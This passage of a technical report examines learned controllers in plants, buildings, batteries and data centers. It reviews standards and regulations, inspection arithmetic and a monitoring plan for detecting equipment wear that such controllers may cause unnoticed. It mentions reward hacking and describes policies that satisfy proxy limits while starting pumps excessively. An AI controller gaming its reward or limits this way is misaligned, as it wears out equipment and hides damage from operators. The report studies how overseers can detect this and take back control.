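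The report also warns about reward hacking and suggests that an independent system check the rewards the AI appears to earn. For a plant, an inspection or a separate damage estimate could do this. Another suggestion is a supervisor that keeps the AI within a safe range of actions or states, which helps with wear only if that range takes damage into account. In the report, "drift" means changes in the data or in the relationships a model has learned, not ageing equipment.

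Nemko, a testing and certification company, points out that a technical report of this kind offers guidance, not mandatory requirements. The report's planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will be stricter. *Artificial intelligence*, the project's page on the website of the German standards institute DIN, describes Part 1 of the successor as a set of requirements for use with existing safety standards. Part 1 covers, among other subjects, the use of conventional safety functions to protect an AI-controlled system.

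TS 22440 was still in draft at its latest recorded stage. ISO/IEC closed comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, on April 11, 2026. Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described the direction of the work in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, before a meeting of the group. Kindermann wanted AI developers to manage requirements and versions properly and to prove that their concept is valid. For a plant controller, that proof could include evidence on wear, but the published scope does not require it.

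### Guidance from the cybersecurity agencies

In December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners published voluntary guidance for operators of critical infrastructure. It recommends limiting active AI control without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also recommends that operators be able to disable the AI and return the plant to conventional automation or manual control. They should set thresholds for doing so, such as minimum levels of AI performance or safety.

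These measures address faults that people can notice. An operator who watches every command may still see nothing wrong with a pump start that uses up 1/50,000 of a motor's life. The guidance does not appear to require evidence about equipment wear, though its thresholds could easily include starts per week or inspection results.

Two of its other recommendations help with wear directly. One is to log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from other users and machines. Otherwise, an engineer may be unable to tell whether the policy or an operator started a pump. The other is to train people for the risk that they come to depend on AI and forget how to run the equipment without it. Switching back to manual control does not protect the equipment if the operators on shift have not done it for years.

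### Management of change in the United States

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) rule on process safety management has applied since 1992 to plants with large quantities of hazardous chemicals. Such a plant must follow a written management-of-change procedure before it changes its technology, equipment or procedures. The procedure must cover the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures, the time period for the change and who authorizes it. The plant must also train the affected workers before start-up.

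Transferring control of valves from operators to a learned policy is clearly a change of technology or procedure. Retraining the policy is harder to classify, because the rule exempts a *replacement in kind*, one that satisfies the design specification. If the specification contains only proxy limits, a retrained policy can satisfy it and still start the pump 144 times a day. Plants can prevent this by including maximums for pump starts, valve travel and time near each limit in the specification. Fully reviewing every version of a controller that retrains daily is impractical, so the plant would have to approve the retraining procedure and automatically test each version against those maximums.

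The same rule requires inspections of pressure vessels, pipes, pumps and some other equipment. Their frequency must follow manufacturers' recommendations and good engineering practice, and must increase if past operating experience shows a need. This requirement comes closest to a legal duty to look for accumulated damage, but the past experience it relies on comes from the old controller.

Most office buildings and data centers fall outside the rule, although a very large ammonia refrigeration system can bring a site under it.

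### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act reserves its most extensive duties for "high-risk" systems, which include certain safety components of critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, this category covers critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A large data center could qualify, but a chemical plant or an office building normally would not, at least under this heading.

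A controller also has to be a safety component to be classed as high-risk. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain how to classify systems. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, reports that under the draft, AI in critical infrastructure must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity to qualify, which excludes optimization functions. A policy that only saves cooling energy would therefore probably not be high-risk, even if it wore out the chillers that the data center depends on. It probably would be high-risk if it also replaced the protection against overheating.

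The European Union has also postponed the Act's deadlines for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and has been in force since July 27, 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the original date as August 2, 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new deadlines as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the necessary standards and guidelines.

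Two further changes affect equipment makers. A narrower definition of a safety component applies from August 2, 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that AI in machinery now falls mainly under machinery-sector rules, to avoid overlap.

Even for a high-risk controller, the Act's main duties concern risk management, records, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A provider would have to consider wear that could endanger people, but the Act does not specify how to measure it.

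| Rule or guidance | Status in late 2026 | Evidence on accumulated damage |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and 61511 | Published standards | Not for the equipment under control; proof tests cover the safety system |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024, guidance only | None specifically required |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft at its latest recorded stage | None named in the published scope |
| CISA and partners | Published in December 2025, voluntary | None specifically required |
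| OSHA process safety rule | Binding on covered plants | Inspections required, but no separate evidence for a new controller |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 | No specific test |

An owner can comply with everything in the table without knowing whether a new controller wears out the equipment faster. The practices that would reveal faster wear come from mechanical integrity, the branch of engineering that keeps pipes, vessels and machines fit for use.

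### Operating windows for a learned controller

API RP 584 describes integrity operating windows, which already link operating conditions to damage. A plant that has these windows can adapt them to a learned controller in three ways.

It can add windows for time spent near a limit. In the heat-ageing illustration, an informational window set at 10% of each month at 90 °C, twice the operators' share, would flag the policy within the first month, whereas the existing limit would never flag it.

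Next, it can add windows for starts, valve travel and temperature cycles, and include the pumps and compressors that such windows usually leave out.

Alerts should go to the inspector as well as the operator, who sees only that the policy has stayed within every limit. The inspector knows which assumptions the next inspection date depends on.

### How a new controller can invalidate an inspection date

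*Risk-based inspection* directs the most effort to the equipment with the highest risk. API RP 580 sets out the principles, and API RP 581 gives a method of calculation. Risk is the probability of failure multiplied by its consequences, and the method estimates the probability as

P(t) = G · F · D_f(t)

where G is the usual failure rate for that type of equipment, F is a factor for how well the site manages safety, and D_f is a damage factor that grows with time. The plant inspects before the risk reaches a chosen maximum. For a thinning pipe, D_f depends on the corrosion rate, the wall thickness, the time in service, and the number and quality of past inspections. A new controller usually enters the calculation through the corrosion rate, and if nobody updates the rate, the calculated risk stays the same.

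API RP 580 calls for a reassessment after significant process changes. Plant staff may fail to treat a new controller as such a change, because the documented flows, feeds and limits stay the same.

A simpler rule from API's piping inspection code, API 570, shows what can go wrong. It generally sets the longest interval at half the pipe's remaining life, with a maximum of five or ten years for most pipes. Take an invented pipe that started with an 11 mm wall and has corroded at 0.15 mm a year for 20 years. It now has 8 mm left and needs at least 5 mm, so its remaining life is

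(8 − 5) / 0.15 = 20 years

and the next inspection can wait ten years. If a new controller now triples the corrosion rate to 0.45 mm a year, the pipe reaches its minimum thickness after 6.7 years, more than three years before the inspection. Half the remaining life allows for a doubling of the rate and no more.

Even an early inspection can lead to the wrong answer if the engineer uses the average thinning rate since the pipe was new. After two years under the new controller, the wall is down to 7.1 mm.

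| Rate used | Corrosion rate (mm a year) | Remaining life | Half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 22 years | 0.18 | 11.8 years | 5.9 years |
| Since the controller took over | 0.45 | 4.7 years | 2.3 years |

If inspectors used the long-term average rate to schedule the next inspection, it would come more than a year after the pipe had become too thin. Inspectors normally calculate both the long-term and recent rates, and they should rely on the recent rate after a change of controller.

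The first inspection has to be early enough to be safe but late enough to detect a change in the corrosion rate. One way to schedule it is to take the worst plausible rate and inspect at half the life it implies. If the engineers think the controller could at most quadruple the old rate, to 0.6 mm a year, the pipe would last five years and they would inspect it after two and a half. By then, a doubling of the old rate would have removed 0.375 mm more than expected. With an error of 0.2 mm per reading, the average loss at five measuring points has a standard error of about 0.13 mm, so the inspection would probably detect even a doubling.

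### Measurements by sector

The intervals below are typical, and practice varies between sites.

| Sector | Measurement | What it detects | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | Capacity test | Lost capacity, whatever the cause | Every 50 to 100 cycles in laboratories; often yearly in grid storage |
| Batteries | Differential voltage analysis | Whether lithium or electrode material was lost | With some capacity tests; rarely on vehicles |
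| Buildings | Vibration analysis of compressors, pumps and fans | Bearing wear, imbalance, misalignment | Monthly to quarterly; continuously on some large machines |
| Buildings | Oil analysis of chillers | Metal particles, moisture, acid | Yearly, or more often on large machines |
| Buildings | Eddy-current test of chiller tubes | Pits, thinning, cracks | Every one to five years |
| Data centers | Copper and silver coupons | Corrosive air | 30 days at a time |
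| Data centers | Coolant samples | Acidity, spent additives, bacteria | Monthly to quarterly |
| Chemical plants | Ultrasonic wall thickness | Thinning at the measured points | Every few years, up to about ten |
| Chemical plants | Metal coupons in the process stream | Average corrosion rate, some pitting | About 90 days at a time |
| Chemical plants | Diameter and thickness of furnace tubes | Creep and thinning | At major shutdowns, every three to six years |
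| Chemical plants | Vibration and oil analysis of pumps and compressors | Wear of bearings, gears and seals | Monthly to quarterly |

*Capacity tests* fully charge and discharge a battery under fixed conditions. They measure how much capacity the battery has lost but not why, so loss caused by a charger that plates lithium can look the same as loss caused by a hot garage.

*Differential voltage analysis* gives part of the cause. The slope of the cell's voltage combines the slopes of its two electrode potentials,

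dV/dQ = dU₊/dQ − dU₋/dQ

where Q is the charge passed and U₊ and U₋ are the potentials of the positive and negative electrodes. Each electrode produces its own peaks in a plot of dV/dQ. If two graphite peaks move closer together, the graphite has lost storage capacity. If their spacing stays the same but they shift relative to those of the positive electrode, the cell has probably lost lithium. The charge has to be slow, typically about 20 hours, or the peaks blur.

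A battery can lose lithium to plating or to the film that grows on the graphite. Comparing it with a battery of the same age, with similar use and temperatures, helps to distinguish the two causes, because the film should have grown about as much in both batteries. If the battery with the learned charger has lost much more lithium, plating is the likely reason.

A laboratory weighs *corrosion coupons* before exposure, then cleans and reweighs them afterwards. The corrosion rate in millimeters a year is

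rate = 87.6 · W / (ρ · A · t)

with the weight loss W in milligrams, the density ρ in grams per cubic centimeter, the area A in square centimeters and the time t in hours. A steel coupon of 20 cm² loses about 390 mg in 90 days at 0.1 mm a year and 770 mg at 0.2. Any laboratory balance can distinguish these. By the previous section's formula, one thickness gauge reading on each of two pipes would need 11 years.

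A coupon measures only its own corrosion, so it needs to be made of the same steel as the most vulnerable pipe and placed in a similar flow at a similar temperature. At Richmond, a coupon with as much silicon as the elbow would have made the pipe look safe. Coupons can quickly show that a controller has made the fluid more corrosive, but inspectors still have to measure the pipe wall.

Data centers monitor corrosion with coupons of copper and silver instead of steel, and measure the film that corrosion leaves on them. A common standard, ANSI/ISA-71.04, classes the air as mild if the film grows by less than 30 nanometers a month on copper and 20 on silver. A data center that lets a policy use more humid air can compare film growth in a month before the change and a month after it with similar weather.

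*Vibration analysis* detects regular impacts. Each time a ball in a bearing rolls over a damaged spot on the outer ring, it causes a small shock. In a typical bearing, the frequency of these shocks is about 0.4 times the number of balls times the shaft speed, so a bearing with nine balls turning at 25 revolutions a second produces a peak near 90 Hz in the vibration spectrum. A policy that keeps changing the speed also moves the peak, so technicians should take readings at fixed speeds.

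Inspections have to measure the kind of damage that the policy is most likely to cause. In the tank's pump, frequent starts damage the motor's windings, which technicians check with electrical insulation tests. A good vibration reading would not rule out this damage.

### A monitoring plan

Suppose a building has two identical chillers that carry the same load. The owner lets a learned policy control one and keeps the other on the old rules for comparison. The manufacturer designed them for four starts a day, and the site normally tests the tubes every three years.

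| When | What to measure | When to stop the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before takeover | Tubes, oil, vibration at fixed speeds; starts over the past year | Do not start without a complete baseline |
| Daily | Starts, hours near each limit, valve travel | More than 28 starts in any seven days |
| Monthly | Vibration at the same fixed speeds | A bearing peak doubles from its baseline, but not on the other chiller |
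| Every three months | Oil samples | Metal particles rise clearly faster than on the other chiller |
| After one year | Tubes of both chillers | New thinning or cracks clearly exceed those on the other chiller |
| After each retraining | Starts and valve travel in simulation | Either exceeds the approved maximum |

The daily checks matter most at first because they show changes within days, but they measure use, not damage, so the later inspections are still necessary. If the tube test after a year shows no difference, the interval can lengthen to two years and then return to three.

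Two chillers can differ for reasons unrelated to control. The baseline accounts for differences that already existed, and the owner can swap the controllers after the first year to see whether wear is still faster under the same policy. One pair is still weak evidence, so an owner with many sites should pool the results from all of them.

The stopping rule has to allow for repeated checks. If an engineer compares accumulated wear every quarter and stops the policy as soon as the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, the chance of a false alarm over four checks is about 13%, compared with 5% for a single check. Raising the threshold to 2.36 standard errors brings the chance back to 5% but delays the detection of real damage. The higher threshold is reasonable for a cheap pump, but the owner of a pressure vessel should accept more false alarms, since each one only means losing some energy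 savings while inspectors look at the vessel.

A missed inspection should also stop the policy. The policy's permission to run could expire on the inspection date, and the old controller would then take over until someone entered the results. Postponing an inspection would then have an immediate consequence, whereas the Port Neches plant could skip its recommended flushing and keep running.

Finally, the plan should name a person and a deputy who can return control to the old system at any hour without asking for approval. Every operator should have the same authority in a sudden problem. The named person is responsible for responding to slow damage, which means reading inspection reports and acting on them even when the plant seems to be running well. That person's bonus should not depend on the energy savings.

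The old controller has to stay ready, so operators should practice switching back to it, perhaps every three months. After a real switch back, engineers should recalculate the inspection dates to allow for the metal already lost.

### The record so far

There is no known public long-term record of wear under a learned controller for any battery fleet, building, data center or chemical plant. The closest evidence is the simulated battery lifetimes, the 100-cycle test on real cells and the robot's plastic tools, all described in earlier sections. The longest documented run in a chemical plant is on the column at ENEOS Materials, but Control Global and the other published accounts of it include no wear measurements.

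Also, no publicly known investigation has found that a learned controller damaged industrial equipment. This is mildly reassuring, because a dramatic failure at one of the well-known sites would probably have become public, but it is weak evidence about slower damage. By the rule of three, four years without a failure on one column are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.75 a year, and the rule is too optimistic for wear.

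Slow damage could also go unreported. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigates serious chemical releases, not bearing wear. The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to high-risk systems, and a controller used only to save energy would probably not count as one. Vendors and operators have little reason to publish disappointing maintenance records.

It is also hard to trace a failure to the control policy. If the tank's pump motor burned out after 347 days, a technician would probably record a motor failure and replace the motor. No one would connect the failure with the policy until someone counted the starts in the control log.
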